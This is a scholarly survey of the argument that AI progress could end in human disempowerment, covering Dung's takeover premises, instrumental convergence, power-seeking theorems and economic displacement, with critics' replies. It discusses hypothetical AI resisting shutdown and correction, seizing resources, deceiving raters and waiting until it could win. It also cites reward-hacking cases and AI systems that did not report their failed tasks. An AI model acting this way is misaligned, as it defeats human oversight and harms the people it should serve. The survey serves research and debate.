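# The Argument from AI Progress to Catastrophe and Its Critics

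## What the argument from AI progress to catastrophe claims

Many researchers think that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could end in human extinction, or in a world where people have permanently lost control of their own future. Others think the fear is confused, or at least premature. The writers who make the case disagree among themselves about a good deal, including how suddenly the catastrophe would come and whether any AI system would have to aim at it. But most versions go through roughly the same six steps:

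1. AI comes to exceed people at most valuable work.
2. Companies and governments build such systems, give them autonomy and use them widely.
3. The systems' aims, or their effects on society, diverge from what people want.
4. People lose the ability to correct them.
5. The loss is permanent and catastrophic.
6. All this may come soon enough that people need to act now.

The first five steps form a chain, in which each assumes that the earlier ones have happened. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a well-known version of the argument this way in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The call to act now does not follow from these steps alone, because someone could accept all five, expect them to take two centuries, and reasonably leave most of the problem to later generations.

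The steps don't require AI to have goals of its own or to improve itself overnight. Alex Flint's 2021 essay *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* makes the case without either assumption. Flint starts from the fact that every powerful institution so far has needed people as working parts. If all the humans in a justice system vanished, for example, nobody would serve a summons. AI may remove that dependence. People would then tinker with powerful systems as they now tinker with aeroplanes and cell phones, and would gain power within years or decades. Flint argues that past gains in human power have brought more existential risk. Because this reasoning assumes so little, it gives people grounds to worry about AI but doesn't predict that they will lose control of it. Flint deliberately takes no stance on whether they will.

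### Four ways to disagree

A sceptic can deny a premise or deny that one step follows from another. A sceptic can also accept the steps but give the whole sequence a low probability, or accept the risk but deny that it is urgent. People often fail to distinguish these replies, even though evidence that refutes one may not affect the others.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject some of the argument's premises. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they grant that AI may become far more advanced than it is today, but they expect people and organisations to stay in control of it. They consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. Other sceptics doubt that AI will become so capable. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini considered it a serious possibility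 that language models would outdo human experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, but also that they would improve only in ordinary ways. Carlini suspected that something fundamental would eventually get in the way, but admitted to having no idea what, and pointed out that none of the limits people have proposed is based on a physical law.

Müller and Cannon (2021) challenged the argument's logic rather than its premises. They reduced the standard case to two premises: that AI may reach a superintelligent level at which it escapes human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first needs general intelligence, while the second needs only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching whatever goal one has. A forum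 post about the paper, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, includes their caveat that AI may still be an existential risk even if this argument fails. Häggström (2021) replied that the standard argument survives. The flaw does look repairable, since the ambiguity disappears if "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals in both premises. Whether that skill alone would let a system escape human control is then a factual question, and anyone who doubts it is disputing the first premise.

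Someone who finds every step plausible may still think catastrophe unlikely, because all the steps together can be no more probable than the least probable one. Carlsmith estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%. He found even 5% disturbing, though many people would call that a sceptic's estimate. Whether a low estimate makes someone a sceptic depends on how they think people should respond to a small chance of losing everything.

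On urgency, Narayanan and Kapoor compare looking beyond the next stage of advanced AI to trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the first Industrial Revolution. They say such predictions would have been futile, although thinking about the coming industrial world would have been useful. By contrast, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that when a harm would be irreversible, whoever says a system is safe bears the burden of proof. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, describe the tension governments face as an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

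### What the terms mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. This definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord. Permanence separates existential catastrophes from the disasters that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls "catastrophic", which affect something like a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery. Europe, for example, recovered after the Black Death killed a third of its population.

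Disempowerment means that humanity can no longer determine its own future, whether or not people survive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a relative form, in which people stay prosperous while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, and an absolute form, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Whether the relative form is a catastrophe depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of human potential. Carlsmith treats the claim that disempowerment would be catastrophic as a separate premise, and does not assume that humans should always keep power. The worry is about disempowerment by AI systems that people have lost control of.

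An AI system is misaligned when its aims or behaviour differ from what its designers or users intend. This can happen without a programming mistake, because a system can do exactly what its training rewarded, and the reward can be a poor measure of what the designers wanted. Alignment is the technical problem of preventing this. Navaie uses "AI safety" for the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which also includes company procedures and regulation. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An AI system that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off is misaligned, but people haven't lost control of it in this sense.

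Much of the dispute depends on the difference between capability, what a system can do, and deployment, what people use it for and let it do. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process that leads from capability to deployment into stages, in which researchers invent new methods, companies turn the methods into products, and individuals or firms adopt the products. Diffusion is the broader process by which people and organisations take up a technology and reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor locate both the benefits and the risks mainly in deployment, so in their view a large advance in the laboratory changes little until people use it. However, an AI company may be the first and heaviest user of its own systems, so deployment in the relevant sense could begin before any customer sees a product.

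An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A system with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may need only minutes itself. Reliability is how consistently and safely a system does what it can do on average. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight to Paris but won't book one to London by accident. That example comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor, Carlini and the AI 2027 team, whose scenario has AI transforming the world very quickly. All of them thought that AI systems might still make such blunders in 2029.

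Transaction costs are the costs of employing workers other than their pay, such as recruiting, training, managing and replacing them. An employer who hates interviewing might accept slightly worse work from an AI system to avoid it.

Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) would be AI that could do virtually everything top human experts can, including learning and adapting, but faster and more cheaply. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and build more capable successors. If this made capabilities climb very rapidly, many writers would call the result an intelligence explosion.

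### Takeover, displacement and normal technology

The takeover argument is that misaligned AI will become able to disempower humanity, will try to, and will succeed. Carlsmith gives the usual reason to expect an attempt, which is that power helps an agent achieve almost any objective. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung defends a version that ends in permanent disempowerment by 2100.

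The displacement argument is that competition will lead people to hand work, and then decisions, to AI until people have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well because they depended on people's labour and cooperation, and that AI would end this dependence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view is that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, and can stay under human control. They expect the change to be large but to take decades.

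The two arguments for catastrophe start from much the same premise and reach much the same conclusion, but they differ on how people lose control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, distinguishes them from conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize power. In a takeover, AI systems work against the people who try to correct them, whereas in displacement they may do just what their owners ask, while each owner fears losing business to a less cautious rival. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins the basic case with the claim that superhuman AI systems are likely to be "goal-directed". Refuting that claim would badly weaken the takeover argument but barely affect the displacement argument. Aligning each system perfectly with its designers' intentions would remove the usual motive for a takeover, but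 Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would not be enough to stop gradual disempowerment.

The normal-technology view and AI 2027 are closer than they first appear. In the joint essay, both sides agree that AI will behave as a normal technology until something close to strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that their framework will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They don't expect this, because they think building such a system would take a long feedback loop with the real world, which laboratory work can't replace. The AI 2027 side thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Both sides accept that alignment remains unsolved. They disagree most about how far improvements inside AI companies can run ahead of the slow process of trying things out in the world.

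### Where the argument came from

The fear that machines might take control is older than the digital computer. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines to take control. The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of self-improvement, writing in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that the ensuing "explosion" might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good's more famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. People who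 quote the paper often leave out its condition that the machine be docile enough for people to keep it under control, though Gizmodo's account of Good includes it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued at length that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Carlsmith's 2021 report put less weight on sudden leaps in capability and broke the case into premises that readers could dispute one at a time. Flint's essay of the same year kept four steps (attention, concern, intervention and action) and dropped the assumption that AI would be an agent.

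### AI in December 2026

Current systems are well short of strong AGI, but they have improved quickly. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks about half an hour long, though "reliably" is a stricter standard than "often". In mathematics, AI has progressed from competition problems to famous open questions. A year earlier, the joint essay had forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful for mathematics. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, and more than a billion people use it. Reliability has lagged. In February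 2026 Bengio and colleagues called the capabilities of leading systems "jagged", because systems that could answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. They found that developers could reduce the failure rate, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

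## The argument that misaligned AI will take control

The takeover argument is about AI systems more capable than today's, so the failures of current systems do little to refute it. When Dung wrote it out in 2024, most of the case for extreme risk was in blog posts, forums and think-tank reports, and critics had no clear target. Dung gave them one with five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
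2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by then, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds it, at least some AI of this kind will be misaligned.
4. If misaligned AI of this kind exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If some of it tries, it will have succeeded by 2100.

The argument is valid, so if all five premises are true, AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The conclusion must therefore be at least as probable as all five premises being true together. Someone who gives each of the first four premises a 70% chance, assuming each time that the earlier ones hold, and treats the fifth as certain should put the chance of disempowerment at 24% or more. This figure is a minimum because people could lose control in other ways. Dung's main example is a group that deliberately releases an AI system to attack humanity. Refuting a premise would therefore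 remove this argument's support for the conclusion, but wouldn't show that people are safe.

### What "capable" means

Dung counts an AI system as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed if it tried. This is stricter than ordinary speech, in which someone can be capable of a thing and still fail when they try. In Dung's sense, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating Dung at chess because he would win if he tried, even though he might lose on purpose.

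This definition makes the last premise almost a tautology. The only gap is that a system might start before 2100 and finish afterwards. Anyone who thinks people could fight back or shut the system down is doubting the first premise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of even very advanced AI, so they are best read as denying that premise.

Dung thinks an AI system might be able to take control by beating people in only a few fields that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The main evidence is that humans dominate other mammals because of their superior intelligence. Unlike humans and other animals, AI systems also don't get tired, and they can share information almost instantly. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one could probably run hundreds of thousands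 of copies. People may also connect such systems to the internet or to military equipment to make them more useful, and the systems might help design their successors.

The comparison with other mammals suggests that a large advantage in intelligence tends to bring power over time. This is weaker than the premise, and doesn't show that a system with an advantage in some fields would win if it tried to take control from opponents who own the data centres and have armies.

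Dung relied on scaling to argue that such AI is feasible by 2100. Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Researchers had found that language models got better at predicting text smoothly as each of these grew. Dung was writing when OpenAI's GPT-4 was a leading model, and judged that the gap between GPT-1 and GPT-4 was much larger than the gap between GPT-4 and human-level reasoning. Dung also cited Ajeya Cotra's projection that the computing power available for the largest training runs would grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. This evidence is now dated, and AI's progress in mathematics since then makes the technical half of the premise easier to believe, although skill at mathematics is poor evidence of skill at winning a conflict.

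Dung fully accepts one objection, that a nuclear war or similar disaster could halt technological progress, and says readers who expect one should lower their estimate. Dung is less persuaded by researchers who say language models lack some essential ingredient of intelligence, such as a causal understanding of the world or the ability to learn from little data. Dung replies that language models already have versions of these abilities, so the critics need to say exactly what is missing and why larger models won't acquire it.

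### Why someone would build it

AI systems that could overthrow humanity could be built even if nobody wants them to have that ability. Companies want systems that do valuable work, governments want systems that win wars, and Dung expects that sufficiently powerful ones will also be able to disempower humanity. Caution at the leading companies would help only for a while, because new algorithms are hard to keep secret and computing power keeps getting cheaper. Once one company can build such a system, many companies and governments will soon be able to, and eventually small groups of citizens will too.

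Governments have managed to restrain nuclear weapons, but Dung doesn't find this apparent counterexample very comforting, because the world has come close to nuclear war several times and more countries have acquired the bomb despite the treaties. AI would also be harder to restrain. Building a bomb takes a large project that other states can watch for, bombs do nothing for economic growth, and everyone agrees that they are dangerous, whereas people disagree about AI. This disagreement is also Dung's answer to those who say that no one would build a machine likely to destroy them, since it takes only one developer who thinks the risk is small.

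A better objection is that a weaker system might try to take control first and fail, doing enough damage to frighten governments into stopping AI development. Dung replies that a system capable of such damage might also be clever enough to wait until it could win. That may be true of one careful system, but if there are many systems of varying ability, some will probably misjudge their chances. The outcome would then depend largely on how governments responded.

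Dung writes mostly about incentives to build *powerful* AI. Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, puts more weight on incentives to build AI that *seeks goals*. The steps are:

1. The largest technology companies are building systems that will outdo people at almost all tasks of economic or military importance.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world.
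3. People can neither specify what the systems will want nor verify what they will do.
4. This can end very badly.

An AI that runs a factory, hiring and firing workers and coordinating copies of itself, is worth more to the owner than one that only gives advice on how to run it. An army will often prefer a drone that makes and carries out its own plans to one that waits for a slow human operator. These examples strengthen a part of the case that Dung treats only briefly. A critic who thinks AI will remain a tool for answering questions has to explain why nobody would pay for anything more.

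Linch also sets no date for superhuman AI. It might take three years or thirty, and Linch thinks this uncertainty is no reason to relax. Someone who rejects Dung's first premise because 2100 seems too early therefore still has to answer Linch's whole argument. But Linch's conclusion is vaguer, because it says only that things "can" end badly. When Linch posted the essay on a forum as *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, a reader who was working on a refutation of AI doom welcomed this moderation. Linch replied that the essay was, if anything, less hedged than usual, since many expressions of uncertainty had been cut to make it more pleasant to read. The word "can" makes the conclusion easier to defend, but it is consistent with a chance of one in two or one in ten thousand.

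### Why some of it would be misaligned

The usual argument for expecting misalignment starts from what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence and goals are largely independent. If this is right, making a system more intelligent doesn't give it good aims. Developers have to instil them, and they do this through training because they don't write aims into the system directly. As Linch explains, they first train a network to predict text and then reward it for acting as a helpful assistant in a variety of situations.

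Developers may choose the reward badly, or the system may learn an aim that matches theirs only in training. Thorstad (2026) gives examples of both in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a paper critical of the takeover argument. Researchers rewarded one AI agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

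Dung expects the problem to get worse as systems improve. If a system is better at science than its supervisors, they may be unable to tell its discoveries from plausible falsehoods. A system that meant to take control would have reason to behave well until it was ready. Engineers now correct alignment failures by trial and error, but if a system could disempower humanity, they might have no chance to correct the first serious failure. If many groups can build such systems, every group has to align its own successfully.

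In a forum discussion of Dung's paper in April 2024, Matthew Barnett objected that language models had already weakened this case. GPT-4 rarely followed the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. When it failed, it was usually because it couldn't do the task. Dung answered that the worry concerned stronger systems. A system that learns from human ratings may do what its raters intend only until it is clever enough to get better ratings by deceiving them. Barnett thought the behaviour of real systems should count for more than such theories, which had predicted little so far, and suggested that each generation of aligned AI could help people align the next. Dung grants in the paper that this might work, but only if several optimistic assumptions hold, including that lessons from weaker systems apply to dangerous ones and that the first developer to build a dangerous one acts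 responsibly. Researchers have since caught models misbehaving in tests, but tests of systems too weak to take over can't establish what stronger ones would do.

Under Dung's definition, a system is misaligned if it departs even slightly from its designers' aims. Thorstad points out that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would qualify. Some misaligned AI is almost inevitable in that sense, but such a small fault would not give a system reason to take control. To be likely to try, a system would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed their loss. The agents with the buckets and keys were very simple systems, and their errors were nowhere near that serious. If defenders of the argument count small faults as misalignment, the premise about misalignment becomes nearly certain, but it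 becomes harder to show that a misaligned system would try to take control.

### Why many goals could lead to the same attempt

Dung argues that the details of a misaligned AI's goal hardly matter, because disempowering humanity would help it achieve almost any goal. He is applying Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, according to which intelligent agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals.

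Suppose a system has a goal and chooses whatever actions it expects to further that goal most. If people switch it off, it can do nothing more for the goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If people give the system a different goal, its future actions will no longer serve the present one. So it has a reason to avoid both kinds of correction, whatever its goal is. It also has a reason to acquire money, energy and computing power, since these help with most things. People control nearly all of these resources and might switch the system off, so it has a reason to take control away from them. Dung compares this with what people have done to gorillas. People wanted space to live, and they reduced gorilla populations without ever aiming to.

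A reason to do something may still be outweighed, so Dung adds that a system will try only if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let *W*, *L* and *C* be how well the system's goal would fare if it won, if it lost, and if it went on cooperating. An attempt is worthwhile when

*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and cooperating 0.6, the system should try to take control once its chance of success, *p*, passes 60%. For a system that is capable in Dung's strict sense, *p* is close to 1, so its choice depends on whether winning is better than cooperating. Dung thinks it would be for most misaligned goals, because the resources at stake are enormous and a sufficiently capable system could take them easily. Dung also thinks human extinction is the most likely result, since people use resources and might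 interfere later.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which defends a stronger version of the case, argues that a system with almost any goal would kill everyone if it saw an easy and reliable enough way to do so. The essay counts a system as having a goal if it steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. The system needn't be conscious, and it can have several goals that change over time. The essay also quotes an admission from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism, that it had tried and failed to find a coherent design for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't actively try to get shut down.

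Power often helps a system do the things that earn rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* therefore warns that punishing a system whenever it seeks power might teach it to seek power where nobody is watching.

An obvious objection is that people have goals too, and hardly any of them try to conquer the world. Dung replies that no individual could succeed, and that many people care about others, which makes them "aligned" with the rest of humanity. Dung is more troubled by the thought that minds may be messy. A person has many competing drives, and any one of them, such as a dislike of being the centre of attention, might get in the way of world domination. Dung doubts that AI systems would be like this, because training by reward seems to give a system one final goal, the reward, and make everything else a means to it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems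 do not show*, warns against this sort of inference, because what a system learns to pursue can differ from what training rewards. In the forum discussion, Dung conceded that training by reward doesn't always produce single-minded systems, but thought it often does. Systems that exploit flaws in their reward, like the one with the bucket, do seem to pursue a stupid goal single-mindedly.

### What theorems about power-seeking prove

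Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that power is useful. Thorstad distinguishes this from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue power, and from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, and Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter to Thorstad too. Dung's fourth premise, which Thorstad disputes, is that some misaligned AI will try to take control. This premise requires the strongest of the three claims.

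The best-known attempt to prove something of the kind is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The power of a state is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V\**(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power should reflect only what the agent can still influence. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite.

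Turner and colleagues prove that, under most ways of distributing rewards, states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer, so keeping options open tends to be the best policy. An agent that has shut down has no options. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to one of two rooms and stay there, with different rewards assigned to the three outcomes at random. Shutting down will be best one time in three, or about one time in a hundred if there are a hundred rooms.

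Thorstad first objects that this result is about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to hoard resources at others' expense. They also use "power" to mean just the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wants to save the whales would seek too.

Thorstad then imagines that engineers replace the single off-state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep in endless ways but can never leave. By the same theorem, most sets of rewards would now favour going to Dreamland, so the danger would have an easy fix. If this fix fails because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them about equally, then counting states was never a good way to predict what an agent would do.

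Thorstad's last objection is that neither a person's upbringing nor an AI's training produces values at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing can help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most of these options are bad, but it doesn't follow that a person who helps her was lucky not to become a murderer.

This seems right, and it means that the theorem alone can't establish the takeover argument. But the reply depends heavily on training going well. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that disempowering humanity is worse than shutting down. A defender of the takeover argument can agree that the system would see this and still doubt that it would care. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, when asked, refused to infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. That is some evidence of moral understanding,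 but weak evidence of how a much more capable system would act.

According to Thorstad, J. Dmitri Gallow found that an agent whose goals nobody knows would have only a few general tendencies: to keep its options open, to preserve its current goals and to leave less to chance. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, because it would have fewer agents to deal with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second tendency, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational in how it pursues its goals without trying to preserve them. If so, a system might let people change its goals, though it would still have a reason to stop them from switching it off.

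*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) partly defends the convergence thesis. In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger range of results, and on several ways of making this precise, agents with unknown goals tend to choose more power. But often neither of two options gives an agent more power in a sense that would predict which one it chooses. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 25%, leaving the others equally likely. An agent that would be happy with all the outcomes but one will rule out the bad one. An agent that would be happy with only one will raise its chance to 25%, since ruling out another outcome would raise it to only 11%.

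Near-absolute power is different because an agent that had it could bring about almost anything with near certainty. Almost any goal would give an agent a reason to want such power, unless the agent was already doing very well by that goal or the attempt would set the goal back badly. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and relatively little about agents in a world where many others can resist them.

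*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without assuming anything about how an agent's goals arise. It derives a reason to resist human override from premises about the agent's persistence, but concedes that the result is "an incentive, not a prediction", because it gives the incentive's direction but not its size. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a related point, that an AI system might want power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it. States, for example, compete for power and may still give some weight to the welfare of foreigners. In the inequality above, even modest concern for people lowers the value of winning, possibly below the value of cooperating.

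### Whether conquest would pay

Barnett argued in the debate over Dung's paper that even a system that doesn't care about people at all would probably rather trade with them than fight. War is destructive and risky, so two rational parties who know enough about each other and can negotiate will usually find a deal that leaves both better off. Economists' standard models of war assume that the parties care nothing for each other, and Barnett says the models' conclusions hold even when one party is much more powerful. A system that could earn a fortune by selling its work would have little reason to attack its customers. It would also have a reason to support property law, since more capable AI systems might later want what it owned.

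For systems that could win only with heavy losses, this is another denial that a misaligned system would try to take control. But Dung's premise is about systems that would succeed if they tried. If many people and AI systems of similar strength keep one another in check, perhaps no system is capable in that sense, and the first premise fails instead. The case for trade is weaker where one system, or a coalition of them, could easily take everything. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* quotes an earlier paper's claim that agents of similar ability have reasons to compromise, whereas much stronger ones may simply take what they want.

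Another participant in the forum debate doubted that the economics was so reassuring, because economists still don't agree on why wars happen. War could start through misjudgement. If the AI side thinks it has a 99% chance of winning and the human side thinks its own chance is 50%, each will refuse a settlement worth less than it expects from fighting, and no division of the world can satisfy both. A deal might also fail because nobody could guarantee that AI systems wouldn't dispossess people later, once the systems had grown stronger. And people who consumed a great deal while producing little might have few protectors. The participant gave the example of landlords after communist takeovers.

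Barnett agreed that such a war was plausible but saw no reason to treat it as the default, since people misjudge one another all the time and most of them don't live in war zones. Dung thought that a single unified agent with enough power and no concern for anyone else would probably try to take control, but that the outcome is hard to predict if the AI systems are divided or only partly misaligned. This is a large concession, because it makes the fourth premise depend on how many powerful systems there are and whether they would act together. The strongest reply to Barnett is the problem of broken promises, because a bargain between near-equals may not last if one side keeps getting stronger.

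Even if AI systems and people remained at peace, people could lose control. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the argument must show both that AI could gain vast power and that people would lose theirs. Tarsney likewise notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it when they want the same things. When they want different things and neither will give way, one agent's gain in power is usually the other's loss. AI systems that never broke a law could still come to own most of the economy and leave people with little say over it.

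## The argument that employers will choose AI because it is easier to work with than people

The displacement argument begins with ordinary hiring decisions, in which employers replace workers with AI one job at a time because it costs less and causes less trouble. People who no longer do the work then lose their influence over companies and governments, and eventually can't get it back. Each stage needs its own evidence, because someone could expect mass unemployment and still think people would stay in charge, as voters or as owners of the AI.

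### One employer's choice

Carlini argued in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) that companies would very likely have strong economic reasons to use AI in place of employees "even if humans would do the job better", because software doesn't get tired, ask for a raise, complain about conditions or object to an immoral order. Banks already make a similar choice with their phone menus, where callers go through ten levels of recorded options before they reach a person. Banks do this to save money, not to improve service, and some callers find their answer or give up.

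Carlini also said that a careful employer using AI in March 2025 had to pay someone to check its work. An employee who gets a task beyond their abilities will usually say so and then learn how to do it, but AI systems at the time attempted the task, failed, and neither reported the failure nor learned how to do the task.

Employing people has drawbacks besides their wages. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that humans are "pretty unreliable and kind of a pain to employ". Employers don't want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour, and Duvenaud expects adults to seem similarly unappealing compared with capable machines.

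SaaStr, a business that publishes advice for software companies, has described choosing AI over people. It went from more than 20 employees to three, plus more than 20 AI agents. Its essay calls the agents "easier" than people, but not better in every way. Some had to be rebuilt two or three times, and managing them takes more than 90 minutes a day. But nobody has to interview them, negotiate their pay, spend 60 to 90 days settling them in, or worry that they will leave within 18 months. This is one firm's account, and the firm has an interest in the matter because its business relies on agents. Its revenue rose 47% in a year, but the essay doesn't show how much of the rise came from the agents. The essay is decent evidence that an employer can prefer AI while knowing its faults, but it tells us little about how many employers will.

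Some invented figures show how a firm could sensibly choose the less productive option:

| Per year | Worker | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Pay, or running cost | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| Transaction costs, or supervision | 35,000 | 25,000 |
| Left for the employer | 15,000 | 45,000 |

The worker produces a third more than the AI system, but the employer makes three times as much by using the AI. To compete, the worker would have to accept pay below 40,000, unless the firm cut its transaction costs below 5,000.

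The figure of 90,000 has to be a fair average that includes the cost of mistakes. If the AI system had a 1% chance each year of making an error that cost the firm 5 million, such errors would cost an average of 50,000 a year, and the employer should keep the worker. A firm that has never seen such an error might leave it out of the calculation.

### Why comparative advantage may not protect wages

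In this example the worker can still get the job back by taking a large pay cut. Economists have a general reason to think something like this will always be possible. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so long as each concentrates on the tasks for which it gives up least. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies the principle to radiologists. The computing power an AI system spends on a task requiring context and judgement could have been used to diagnose thousands of scans, so it makes sense to leave such tasks to the radiologist.

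Suppose that in an hour an AI system can read 1,000 scans or explain results to ten patients, while a radiologist can read ten scans or talk to five patients. In the time each takes to talk to one patient, the AI system could read 100 scans and the radiologist only two, so the radiologist should do the talking. But suppose the hospital can rent as many hours of AI as it likes for $1 each. It can then buy conversations for ten cents each, so an hour of the radiologist's time is worth 50 cents. The radiologist's comparative advantage hasn't changed, and the hospital would gain by hiring the radiologist at 40 cents an hour, but nobody can live on that wage.

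*On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that comparative advantage explains how to divide up work but doesn't determine what anyone earns. The essay compares people with horses. Horses still have work, much of it in entertainment, but the world has 40% fewer of them than in 1890, and Europe has 90% fewer. Econlib also concedes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains.

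Transaction costs can remove even the 40 cents. Duvenaud accepts that people would in principle be employable at some wage, but says that hiring them may not be worth the hassle. Suppose AI improves until it can produce the whole output of the worker in the table for 27,000 a year, supervision included. The worker is then worth at most 27,000 to the firm, but employing them costs 35,000 before any pay. The firm would lose 8,000 a year even if the worker were unpaid, so no positive wage is low enough to make hiring them worthwhile.

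*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can employ both people and AI, also ties the value of a worker to the price of AI. In the model, a worker with the same capabilities as the AI saves a firm exactly the cost of one machine. Good coordinators do better than this. They move into teams of AI systems as AI becomes more competent, and they stay employed because they make those systems more productive. But their wages also fall in the case the paper illustrates.

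The example assumes that AI is abundant. If chips or electricity ran short, firms would bid up the price of AI. If the price rose from 27,000 to 60,000, the same worker could earn up to 25,000. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work. That cost could be high for jobs that involve seeing, moving and handling things, which often take far more computation than mathematics does. The paper therefore argues that people could keep essential physical work for a long time, or indefinitely if the supply of computing power has a limit.

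The example also assumes that customers don't care whether a person did the work. They do care in sport and entertainment, and many people will want human company. Carlini doubts that such preferences will support many jobs. Someone who likes their barista's coffee may not be willing to pay five times as much for it as for a machine's.

The 35,000 in transaction costs could also fall. AI might do much of the recruiting, training and scheduling. A person who sells finished work instead of taking a job also spares the buyer most of these costs. If the worker in the example could sell the same output directly for nearly 27,000, they might barely make a living until AI became even cheaper.

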